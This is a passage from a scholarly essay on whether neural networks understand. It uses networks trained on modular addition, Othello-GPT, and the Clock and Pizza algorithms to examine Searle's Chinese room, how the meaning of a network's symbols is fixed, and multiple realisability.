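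His point about rival readings is also weak. To read a long Chinese conversation as stock-market predictions, the person at the window would need a translation manual that added a new rule for each sentence and ended up about as long as the conversation itself, which would hardly count as a reading. But this reply depends on the rival readings being complicated, and some of the rival readings for modular addition are very simple.

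Churchland and Churchland hold that Searle's argument wouldn't apply to a neural network even if the argument were sound, because a network transforms one list of numbers into another and doesn't manipulate symbols by rules. Searle responds with a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a network. Together they answer questions in Chinese, though none of them knows Chinese. An earlier version of the idea appears in a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

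The Churchlands answer that no neuron in a brain understands English either. They also calculate that a gym with one person for each neuron and each connection in a human brain would need 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths, so nobody should trust an intuition about an ordinary gym. This point about size fails for the addition network, because 512 people with pocket calculators could stand in for its neurons in a real sports hall. Searle is also right that being a network rather than a symbol system does not protect a program from his argument. The addition network ran on an ordinary digital computer, which followed rules at every step. If his argument works against any program, it works against this one, so a defender of networks has to reject premise 3.

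### Meaning and conscious experience

Searle claims that a program can't give its symbols meaning. He also claims that understanding requires conscious experience, which a program can't produce. The two claims are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1980 argument doesn't directly support either part of the second claim, but by 2010 he was stating its result in terms of both consciousness and intentionality. Daniel Dennett thinks Searle confused getting meaning from syntax with getting an awareness of meaning from syntax.

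The Chinese room makes it easy to confuse meaning with the conscious experience of understanding. Searle knows that he doesn't understand Chinese because he has no experience of understanding it, and readers who put themselves in his place imagine lacking that experience too. But a state could be about hamburgers without anyone being aware of it. Evaluating the claim about meaning therefore requires an account of what makes a state about something, and several such accounts don't mention consciousness.

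The claim about consciousness needs a different reply, which is that conscious experience may not determine what a person understands. The encyclopedia describes someone who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but who consciously experiences hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" If her experience determined what she understood, 12 would be the wrong answer. It is more natural to think that she understood the question she was asked while having a strange experience. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, reports seeing colours that reveal the next digit, but an unconscious calculation may be producing both.

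Some philosophers still side with Searle. Terry Horgan holds that genuine intentionality requires conscious states, and Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding. If they are right, tracing a network's computations could not establish that it understands unless we could also tell whether it is conscious. Their case is weak for addition, since experience seems to add little to a grasp of sums. People also don't settle what dogs and toddlers experience before crediting them with understanding some words.

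### Which symbol means "one"

The problem of meaning arises in an exact form for the addition network. Suppose that someone multiplies every number from 0 to 112 by the same number u, which isn't zero, and takes remainders after division by 113. Every true sum stays true, because

ua + ub = u(a + b) (mod 113).

With u = 2, the symbol that we read as 60 would stand for 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The symbol for 70 would stand for 27, and the symbol for 17 would stand for 34. The sum 60 + 70 = 17 would become 7 + 27 = 34, which is also true. The same thing happens with every other entry in the table, and with every u from 1 to 112:

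| u | The symbol for 60 means | The symbol for 70 means | The symbol for 17 means | "One" is the usual symbol for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 27 | 34 | 57 |
| 14 | 49 | 76 | 12 | 105 |
| 112 | 53 | 43 | 96 | 112 |

So 112 readings fit the complete table equally well. The symbol for zero keeps its meaning on all of them, but each of the other 112 symbols means "one" on exactly one reading. The alternatives are also simple, since a rule like "double everything" doesn't require a long manual. The reply that worked against Searle's stock-market reading therefore doesn't work here.

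The table's structure still rules out almost every way of pairing the 113 symbols with 113 numbers. Of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁴ possible pairings, only 112 make all the sums true. Further testing could not narrow the choice among those 112, because the table is already complete.

Looking inside the network doesn't help either. Nanda and colleagues found that it uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we double the number that each symbol stands for, the same weights use the frequencies 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. For example, 35 becomes 74, because twice 74 is 148, which equals 35 modulo 113, and 74 gives the same waves as 39. Networks that start from different random weights settle on different frequencies, so the new set looks no less natural than the old one.

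On the network's five circles, the neighbours of the symbol for 0 are the symbols for 8, 42, 11, 35 and 50 respectively, along with their negatives. The symbol for 1 is never among them, so identifying "one" as the neighbour of "zero" would give a different wrong answer on each circle.

This is a small case of an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, because relations with a given structure exist among any large enough collection of things. For instance, any 113 stones can be "added" modulo 113 if someone decides which stone counts as the sum of each pair.

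Part of this objection doesn't apply to the network. The relations between its symbols are causal, not decreed by someone. Each pair of inputs causes a particular output, and interventions can establish how. (Whether someone could find such computations in any physical object, even a wall, is a separate problem.) But the objection still applies to what the symbols stand for, since they fit hours on a 113-hour clock or beads on a ring as well as they fit numbers.

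In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a related but different puzzle about "quus", an invented operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she has always meant plus rather than quus, so that her answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 and not 5.

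The puzzle depends on cases that she has never met. The addition network need not have any such cases, because researchers can check all 12,769 sums. Even after that check, the 112 readings would remain, because they match on every output but differ in what the outputs stand for.

Kripke's puzzle also makes it hard to say what would make the network's answer wrong. Suppose damage made the network answer 5 to 68 + 57, where addition modulo 113 gives 12. It might have made a mistake in addition, or it might now be computing a slightly different operation correctly. A description of what the damaged network does can't settle which, because whether the answer is a mistake depends on what the network should do.

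### What could settle what the symbols mean

A network's internal state can correlate with something in the world without being about it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any network that predicts its data well will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. Philosophers have proposed three main candidates for the further condition such a state must meet to be about its cause.

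On a conceptual-role account, a state gets its meaning from its connections with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that represents kiwis because it is linked to "bird" and "flightless". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended such an account for language models in 2022, arguing that much of meaning doesn't depend on words referring to things.

In the addition network, a symbol's only role is its role in sums. Zero's role is unique because adding zero changes nothing. The other 112 symbols all have the same role, so on this account the network has something like a concept of zero but nothing that could count as a concept of one.

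If the network also multiplied modulo 113, "one" would have a role of its own, because multiplying by it changes nothing. Doubling every number would no longer keep all the equations true, because it would turn 3 × 5 = 15 into 6 × 10 = 30, which is false. This is a reason to expect that the internal states of systems with many connected abilities have more definite contents than those of systems with one.

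A sceptic could still read the new operation as "multiply and then halve", since 6 × 10 halved is 30. Multiplication can therefore fix the meaning of the numbers only if its own meaning is already fixed, which is Newman's problem again.

A second candidate is selection. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping helped earlier hearts get passed on. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training gives a network's states functions in a similar way. Beckmann and Queloz explain that this makes sense of the idea of an error, since a state whose function is to represent one thing misfires when something else activates it.

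Selection explains why the damaged addition network's answer of 5 to 68 + 57 is a malfunction, since training kept the weights that gave the right sums and changed the ones that didn't. But every training example is true on all 112 readings, so training couldn't have favoured one reading over the others. Numbers also can't cause anything, which makes them harder for a network to track than kiwis.

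The history outside the network supports the usual reading, because the researchers' program calculated the sums with ordinary whole numbers. If this history counts, the symbol for 1 means "one" because people use it that way, much like the key marked 1 on a calculator.

According to the encyclopedia, Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that we do the adding when we use adding machines, and the machines are only our tools. But he thought that natural selection or learning could give states real content, so his account allows that an artificial system that learns could have such states. On this account, the network's states could be about numbers even though the calculator's are not, but only if the network had learned about numbers and not just about which symbols go together. A copy of the trained weights might inherit their functions, as a child's heart inherits its function from earlier hearts,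 but a machine that came to have the same weights by chance would have no such functions.

The third candidate is a structural match that the system uses. A map represents a city partly because its lines are arranged like the streets, but cracks in a wall with the same arrangement represent nothing unless someone or something uses them to get around. Beckmann and Queloz cite Iwan Williams and Cameron Yetman's criteria for language models, which require that a feature help cause the relevant behaviour and that the model use the feature in a way that explains why the model succeeds.

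The addition network easily meets both conditions. Its positions form a ring, as the remainders modulo 113 do, and removing the waves that encode the positions ruins its answers. However, it exploits the match with the remainders equally on all 112 readings, because the ring explains its success regardless of which remainder each point is taken to represent.

How much this matters depends on what the network is supposed to understand. The abstract pattern of addition modulo 113 has no special "one", so if the network only has to understand that pattern, there is nothing more to know. Mathematicians accept a similar situation with the square roots of −1, since swapping i and −i changes no truth of complex arithmetic. But if the network has to understand numbers, it is missing something that a child who learns addition gets from counting, such as the knowledge that one is how many noses she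 has.

Suppose someone connected the network to a counter that started at zero and advanced one symbol for each passing car. One symbol would then correspond to a single car, and only one of the 112 readings would still fit. Searle could reply that the counter only supplies more symbols. But the connection would rule out readings that the complete table and all the weights left open, so it contributes something that the symbols alone can't. The example supports his view that structure doesn't fix meaning, but it counts against his claim that connections to the world add nothing.

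### Othello-GPT

The addition network is so simple that its symbols have few relations to exploit. A network that learned the board game Othello is a richer case. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the state of the whole board.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square except the four in the centre, which discs occupy at the start. The network received no rules and no picture of a board. They trained it on about 140,000 real games and, separately, on millions of artificial ones.

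According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes, which were small networks themselves, were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network and 26.2% of the time on a network with random weights. The comparison is important because the list of moves already reveals a good deal about the board, such as which squares are still empty, and a probe can pick this up even from an untrained network.

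Simpler probes, which only compute weighted sums, did little better than chance. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and the error rates of these simpler probes fell below 10%. The network plays both sides in turn, so recording the board this way lets it apply the same rules at every move. The original labels reflected how the researchers thought of the board, which partly hid how the network stored the information.

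None of these probe results shows that the network uses the record, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations until a probe's output showed a different disc on some square. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the network can't have been relying on positions memorised from its training data. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results by pushing the activations along a single direction. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a low error rate, because they show that the record affects the network's predictions.

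Yuan and Søgaard list further weaknesses of probes. A probe can rely on accidental correlations. Separate probes for 64 squares also don't show how the network relates the squares to one another, so they could all succeed even if it had no overall layout of the board. Li and colleagues tried to show this layout by plotting their probes in three dimensions, and the result looked meaningfully arranged. Yuan and Søgaard point out that such a plot can't measure how meaningful the arrangement is. The plot could easily mislead, because moves in Othello flip discs in lines, so neighbouring squares often change together. This could make the probes for those squares similar even in a network that made no use of distance or direction.

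To avoid these problems, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same collections of Othello games. After training on all the artificial games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the results were illegal, far more than two independent predictions at the lower rate would give. A model that kept an accurate board and could update it freely should have done better. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello. On the real games, for example, it raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6% to 13.6%.

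They then tested whether different models had learned the same thing. They looked for a linear map, such as a rotation, that turns one model's activations into another's, and measured how similar the two sets became. In one version, they learned the map without any matching pairs. They report up to 99% accuracy and conclude that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. They present this as a counterexample to the view that such a model can't ground its symbols.

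The agreement is good evidence that the models organise the games in similar ways, and it doesn't depend on probes for single squares. But a map from one model to another doesn't connect either of them to a board. Two people who had memorised the same rule book for answering questions in Chinese would also agree with each other. Agreement also can't replace intervention, because the models could share a structure that none of them used.

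Yuan and Søgaard look for the layout only "up to isomorphism", meaning that any relabelling that preserves the structure counts as the same layout. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees or reflecting it in either diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. This gives four ways to match the 60 symbols to squares, including the usual one, and a complete list of legal games would fit all four equally well. A network could learn from such a list that four of its symbols stand for corners, but not which one stands for the top-left corner.

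## The same task done by different mechanisms

An electronic adder, a pupil with a pencil and the network that rotates points round a circle can all add correctly modulo 113. If they share a capacity, none of their mechanisms is necessary for it. Philosophers call a state or capacity multiply realisable if at least two different kinds of mechanism could each produce it. This definition concerns only what is possible. Whether different mechanisms actually produce the same capacity is a separate question, and small trained networks are a good place to study it because researchers can examine both the task and the mechanism in detail.

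### Octopuses and money

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in 1967. He was arguing against the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, so that pain, for example, might simply be the firing of certain nerve fibres. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. If pain is a type of brain state, then all creatures in pain are in that physical state.
2. Creatures with very different brains, such as people and octopuses, can be in pain.
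3. It is very unlikely that one physical state occurs in all these creatures when they are in pain and never otherwise.
4. Therefore pain is probably not a type of brain state.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, which means that its causes and effects make it pain, whatever it is made of.

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. Economists have a law that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes, shells or figures in a bank's ledger, so a physical description of every payment would be an endless list of alternatives. No law of physics would contain such a list. Fodor concluded that economics can't be reduced to physics and, for the same reason, that psychology can't be reduced to neuroscience.

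### What counts as a different mechanism

Jaegwon Kim accepted in 1992 that mental states might be multiply realisable but thought this was a problem for psychology. He compared pain to jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite give no reason to expect the same results from nephrite. If human pain and octopus pain are physically as different as the two minerals, then studying one tells us little about the other. Kim proposed reducing each kind of pain separately, as physicists explain temperature differently in a gas and in a solid.

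His warning only partly applies to adding machines. Any machine that adds correctly gives the same answer for 4 + 9 and 9 + 4, however it works, because the order of the numbers doesn't change their sum. But the mistakes a machine makes when it breaks depend on its mechanism. A stuck carry in an electronic adder and a missing frequency in the trained network cause quite different mistakes, so studying one wouldn't let us predict how the other fails.

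William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that Putnam's argument describes mental states more coarsely than brain states. It counts human and octopus hunger as the same state, although people and octopuses look for food in very different ways, but treats a small chemical difference as enough to make their brain states different. They argued that the supposed examples of multiple realisation disappear when mental states and brain states are described equally coarsely. They added that neuroscientists already use function when they divide the brain into areas and compare those areas across species.

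McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this works better for animals than for artificial networks. To say that a person and a computer program are in the same brain state, we would have to define brain areas entirely by what they do. A brain area could then be made of neurons or silicon, as Putnam had claimed mental states could.

In 2016 Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed that two things realise a kind in different ways only if another science classifies them differently, the features it classifies them by also help them do the job, and they differ by more than the ordinary variation within the shared kind. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one therefore don't count as different realisations, because what matters in both is the metal's rigidity. Running the trained network's weights on another brand of chip probably doesn't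 count either, since both chips perform the same multiplications.

People can disagree about cases even with such a standard. Shapiro had earlier counted a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew as different realisations. Gualtiero Piccinini counts them as the same mechanism, because both drive in a screw and pull. His example of truly different mechanisms is a spring mousetrap and a glue trap.

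### Chauvinism and liberalism

In 1978, Ned Block named two ways a theory of mind can go wrong. A theory is chauvinist if it denies mental states to systems that have them, and liberal if it grants them to systems that don't. A structural criterion for understanding risks both errors, because it requires a system's inner organisation to reflect the subject matter.

If the criterion for understanding addition modulo 113 requires rotation round a circle, it excludes a pupil who adds in columns and subtracts 113 when the total is too large. Excluding her would be arbitrary, because her steps reflect the structure of addition as well as the network's do. But a criterion that accepts any mechanism that gives the right sums also accepts the complete lookup table, and so no longer differs from a behavioural criterion. To avoid both results, a defender has to describe a group of mechanisms that includes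 rotation and column addition but excludes the table, and explain why membership of that group matters.

Whether two systems belong together depends on how we compare them. In this example the table and the trained network run on the same computer:

| Compared by | Table and network | Network and electronic adder | Network and its copy on another chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Same | Same | Same |
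| Algorithm | Different | Different | Same |
| Hardware | Same | Different | Different |

Comparing outputs is too liberal, because it groups the lookup table with every other system that produces the same outputs. Comparing hardware separates the network from a copy of itself on a different machine, and it doesn't exclude a lookup table running on the same machine as the network. A structural criterion therefore has to compare algorithms.

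Martin Davies's condition for tacit knowledge is that related answers come from a shared mechanism. The table fails this condition, while rotation and columns meet it. A pocket calculator also meets it, so people who deny that calculators understand anything will want a stricter condition. They then have to say which differences between algorithms matter, and an algorithm can be described in more or less detail. Researchers have run into this problem with networks that differ far less than a calculator and a pupil do.

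### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had described. They also reported a new method, which they called "Pizza" because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

Both methods place the inputs a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb. The Clock then multiplies their coordinates to obtain the angle w(a + b). The Pizza only adds the coordinates, which amounts to finding the point halfway between the two numbers. To see what this gives, let s = w(a + b)/2 and d = w(a − b)/2, so that wa = s + d and wb = s − d. Then

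cos(wa) + cos(wb) = cos(s + d) + cos(s − d) = 2 cos(d) cos(s)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = sin(s + d) + sin(s − d) = 2 cos(d) sin(s).

Adding the two points therefore produces

2cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the large brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum of the inputs, while the factor in front is a length that depends on their difference.

For example, on a clock face, the point halfway between 4 and 6 lies on the line from the centre to 5, and the point halfway between 10 and 12 lies on the line from the centre to 11. Both pairs add up to 10 on a clock, and every pair that does so has its halfway point on the straight line from 5 to 11. Each of the other sums has its own line, and together the lines cut the face into slices.

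The network still has to turn a line into an answer. It must treat the two ends of the line alike and double the angle, since the direction gives only half of w(a + b). Absolute values do both jobs roughly, because

|cos(t)| − |sin(t)| ≈ cos(2t),

with an error that never exceeds about 0.17. Units that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute an absolute value, since two of them can handle the positive and negative cases and a later unit can add the results. For example,

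|cos(wa) + cos(wb)|/2 − |sin(wa) + sin(wb)|/2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)).

A similar formula supplies the sine. The scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c are then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the Pizza's weakness. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are each opposite, so their halfway points are all at the centre and the method can't distinguish between the answers 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Modulo 113, the factor for 0 and 56 is only 0.014 at frequency 1. At frequency 14 the same two numbers are seven places apart on the circle, and the factor is 0.98. A network can therefore use several circles, so that pairs with a small factor on one have a larger factor on another.

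Zhong and colleagues compared two transformer designs. One had ordinary attention, which can vary how much it draws on each input. The other had constant attention, which always treats the inputs equally and so can't be used to multiply them. Several tests separated the trained networks:

- With constant attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means that the difference explains everything and 1 that it explains nothing, this network measured 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.
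- When the researchers kept a single circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, it got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular differences. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six, 100%. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get everything right.
- On single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

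The researchers then mixed the two designs in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the trained networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock by these measures. Wider networks changed at a higher share. Some networks in between may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. By the researchers' strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some embeddings looked like a line, others like a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these cases for later work.

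### Whether these are two algorithms or one

The discovery seemed to refute universality, the hypothesis that networks learning similar tasks from similar data develop similar features and circuits. If universality is false, what researchers learn from one network may not apply to another.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this to a program that searches a road network using the same strategy whichever data structure holds its list of places. They propose that the shared strategy is a loose form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each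 remainder corresponds to a set of numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both sets.

A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split up in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. On the circle for frequency 14, the numbers 110, 5, 13, 21 and 29 are neighbours. A neuron tuned to that frequency can respond when the answer is in this group, and neurons tuned to other frequencies narrow down the answer.

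The proposal also explains why trained networks use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that, for modulus 113, every wrong answer scores more than 0.4 below the right one. Ten are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. They trained networks of several designs over a wide range of moduli, and the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

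Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, give a more direct argument. In every design they examined, the total that a first-layer neuron receives is approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts that differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron has the same shift for both inputs, this total equals

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos(φ) − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin(φ).

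All the neurons at one frequency then depend on two quantities, which are the coordinates the Pizza gets by adding two points. If the two shifts are independent, the neurons depend on four quantities, and the inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

The researchers trained hundreds of networks with modulus 59 to see which case occurs. With either kind of attention, the shifts almost always matched. They also downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues presented as a Clock, and found that two quantities explained more than 99% of the variation in a group of its neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in networks like these. Their shorter paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, makes the milder claim that both designs contain Pizza neurons in the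 first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and in the scores.

Part of this disagreement is about which stage of the computation to compare. Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza by the pattern in the final scores, which they explicitly prefer to the details of the circuit. By that measure, their two networks differ a good deal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at what enters the neurons, which is nearly identical in the same two networks. Both findings can be right, but if the later one is, the Clock description is wrong that the ordinary network adds the angles before the neuron stage.

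The result also makes it less certain how the network that learned addition modulo 113 obtains its terms for a + b. Nanda and colleagues described that network's neurons with formulas that include products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues find that simple sums of waves fit first-layer neurons best. The earlier interventions still show that the network depends on the a + b terms and on five frequencies.

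Polger and Shapiro's standard suggests that Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms, even if both fit one general strategy. Clock gets its answers by multiplying coordinates and Pizza by taking absolute values, and this difference predicts different mistakes. A single-circle Pizza fails on opposite numbers, while a single-circle Clock doesn't. It is still unclear how many trained networks are pure cases of either method.

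The shared strategy is attractive as a structural criterion because it covers the Clock and the Pizza but not the lookup table, which uses no waves. However, it also leaves out the electronic adder and the pupil who adds in columns. Even if training always leads networks of this kind to use waves, that gives no reason to think a system must use waves to understand addition.

### Rival circuits for rearrangements

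The same dispute has arisen over a harder task, which is to find the single rearrangement of five objects in a row that has the same effect as two rearrangements done one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and the result usually depends on which of the two is done first, whereas order doesn't matter in addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on this task in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

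Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. In the simplest version, the grid has a single number, which is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up a matrix for each input, multiply the two, and give the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. Adding by rotation is a special case, because a rotation can also be written as a matrix.

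The network in their main example used two sets of matrices, the one just described and a set of larger, four-by-four matrices. Of its 128 neurons, 7 were used for the small matrices, 119 were used for the large ones and 2 never became active. When the researchers removed the product of the large matrices from the neurons' activity, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Across seven different tasks, every network they checked fitted the general method. But which matrices a network used varied with its random starting weights, even when the design and the data were the same. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles, and against strong universality, in which they share circuits.

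In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions but concluded, as McCracken and colleagues report, that the networks sort rearrangements into cosets rather than multiply matrices. One coset might contain all the rearrangements that move the first object to second place. If the first step moves that object to fourth place, and the second step moves whatever is in fourth place to second, the combined rearrangement must be in this coset. This narrows the possible answers from 120 to 24, and similar facts about the other objects narrow them further.

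The mathematics suggests why the earlier interventions didn't rule this out. A grid that records where a rearrangement sends each object is also a list of coset memberships, with a 1 for each coset that contains the rearrangement and a 0 for each that doesn't. The large matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found carry the same information in another form, so removing them would also damage a network that worked by sorting into cosets. An intervention can show that a network relies on some information without showing which operation the network performs on it.

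McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any task of this mathematical type. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they acknowledge that they haven't explored the many cases between addition and rearrangements.

### The same algorithm with more or fewer neurons

Networks can also use the same algorithm but spread it differently over their neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied how this depends on the learning rule, which determines how errors change the weights. They trained networks on addition modulo 31. With some rules, such as one that sends error signals back through fixed random connections, the networks only memorised the training pairs. The networks that generalised all used the same kind of wave-based computation, and none used the alternative that Zhong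 and colleagues had described.

What varied was the number of neurons that took part. The researchers estimated it from the strength aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

Four neurons with strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective number of 2. With the most common learning rule, the 256 neurons in the first layer had an effective number of about 154. When the researchers made the learning signal equally large for every neuron, the effective number rose to 254, while accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. With the common rule, weight decay shrinks the weights of neurons that receive only a weak signal.

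The concentrated and spread-out networks behaved differently in two tests. The researchers deleted neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the most harm. The concentrated network's accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions, and the spread-out network's after 61. But when the networks had to learn subtraction, the concentrated one needed 640 passes through the training data, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out one and 1,410 for a network trained from scratch.

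This is a problem for using transfer as a test of understanding. A system that understood how addition and subtraction are connected should learn subtraction quickly once it has learned addition. Both networks used the same algorithm for addition, but only one learned subtraction faster than a network trained from scratch. The researchers traced about two thirds of its advantage to neurons it had barely been using, so its speed depended largely on spare capacity rather than a better method.

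### The same picture from different networks

All the networks discussed so far learned from examples by small adjustments to their weights. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, from 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce pictures by taking the position of each point and outputting its colour. Some of these networks developed differently, on Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the program bred variations of them. Over many rounds, people arrived at pictures such as a skull, a butterfly and an apple, usually without having aimed at them.

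Kumar and colleagues trained new networks in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks differed internally. To see what each neuron contributed, the researchers drew its activity as an image. Many of the images from the network bred on Picbreeder showed recognisable parts or symmetries of the final picture, while those from its trained counterpart looked like a patchwork.

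The contrast was clearer when the researchers changed single weights. Changing one weight in the bred skull network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the image in ways unrelated to the parts of a skull. The researchers call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it works out related things separately, and entangled, because it mixes things that should be independent.

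The two skull networks give almost the same colour at every point, so they are equal by a behavioural criterion. A structural criterion can distinguish them, because only the bred network has parts that correspond to parts of a face. The contrast is clearer here than between the Clock and the Pizza, two methods that both reflect the structure of the task.

The evidence is limited. The networks are tiny, each draws a single image, and the comparison is mainly visual. The bred networks also had an advantage, because visitors chose images whose variations looked interesting, which may have favoured networks that change in sensible ways. The ordinary networks had only one fixed image to copy, so nothing in their training rewarded a mouth that could open. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, but experiments on single pictures can't establish that. Ordinary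 training gave the network that learned addition modulo 113 a compact method that it used across the whole table, which is a reason not to generalise too quickly.

### Why mechanisms still matter

If many mechanisms can produce the same capacity, it may seem possible to understand the capacity without studying the mechanisms. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued along these lines in 1988 that a neural network is at best one way of implementing the symbolic computations that psychologists already describe, so its details don't matter to psychology.

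McGrath and Russin think this conflates two claims. Multiple realisability supports the claim that mental states are not identical to types of physical state, but not the further claim that scientists can study the mind without studying what produces it. Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the material of the pawns, but an observer who has to work out the rules by watching can learn a great deal from the pieces. For instance, the eight in the front row look alike, so they probably move alike. This clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might not provide it.

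The same point answers Bechtel and Mundale's argument against multiple realisation. They reasoned that if mental states were multiply realised, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and since it is clearly relevant, mental states are not multiply realised. McGrath and Russin agree that neuroscience is relevant but deny that multiple realisation would make it irrelevant. Its relevance depends on whether researchers can interpret a particular brain or network in terms of what its parts do, not on how many other mechanisms are possible.

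They also find the word "implementation" ambiguous. In a strict sense, implementing a computation means carrying out steps that someone has specified completely in advance, which leaves nothing to discover. But psychologists' descriptions are rarely so complete. If a language model turned out to use grammatical structure, researchers could still ask which structures it used and whether they had to be built in. The answers might lead linguists to revise their theories.

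Modular addition supports them even though its rules were known all along. Researchers couldn't tell from those rules that a network would use waves, and Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza algorithm only because some networks didn't fit the expected pattern. Studying particular mechanisms thus revealed more ways a system can add. A structural criterion has to be tested against all the known ways, since a criterion that seems reasonable when only one mechanism is known may turn out to exclude others for no good reason.

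McGrath and Russin don't claim to have shown that any existing network shares a human mental capacity. They say showing this would require more detailed technical work on particular models and further philosophical argument. Their argument is about how scientists find things out, so it doesn't settle whether a network that adds with waves and a pupil who adds in columns understand the same thing.

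## Functional organisation and how to find it in a network

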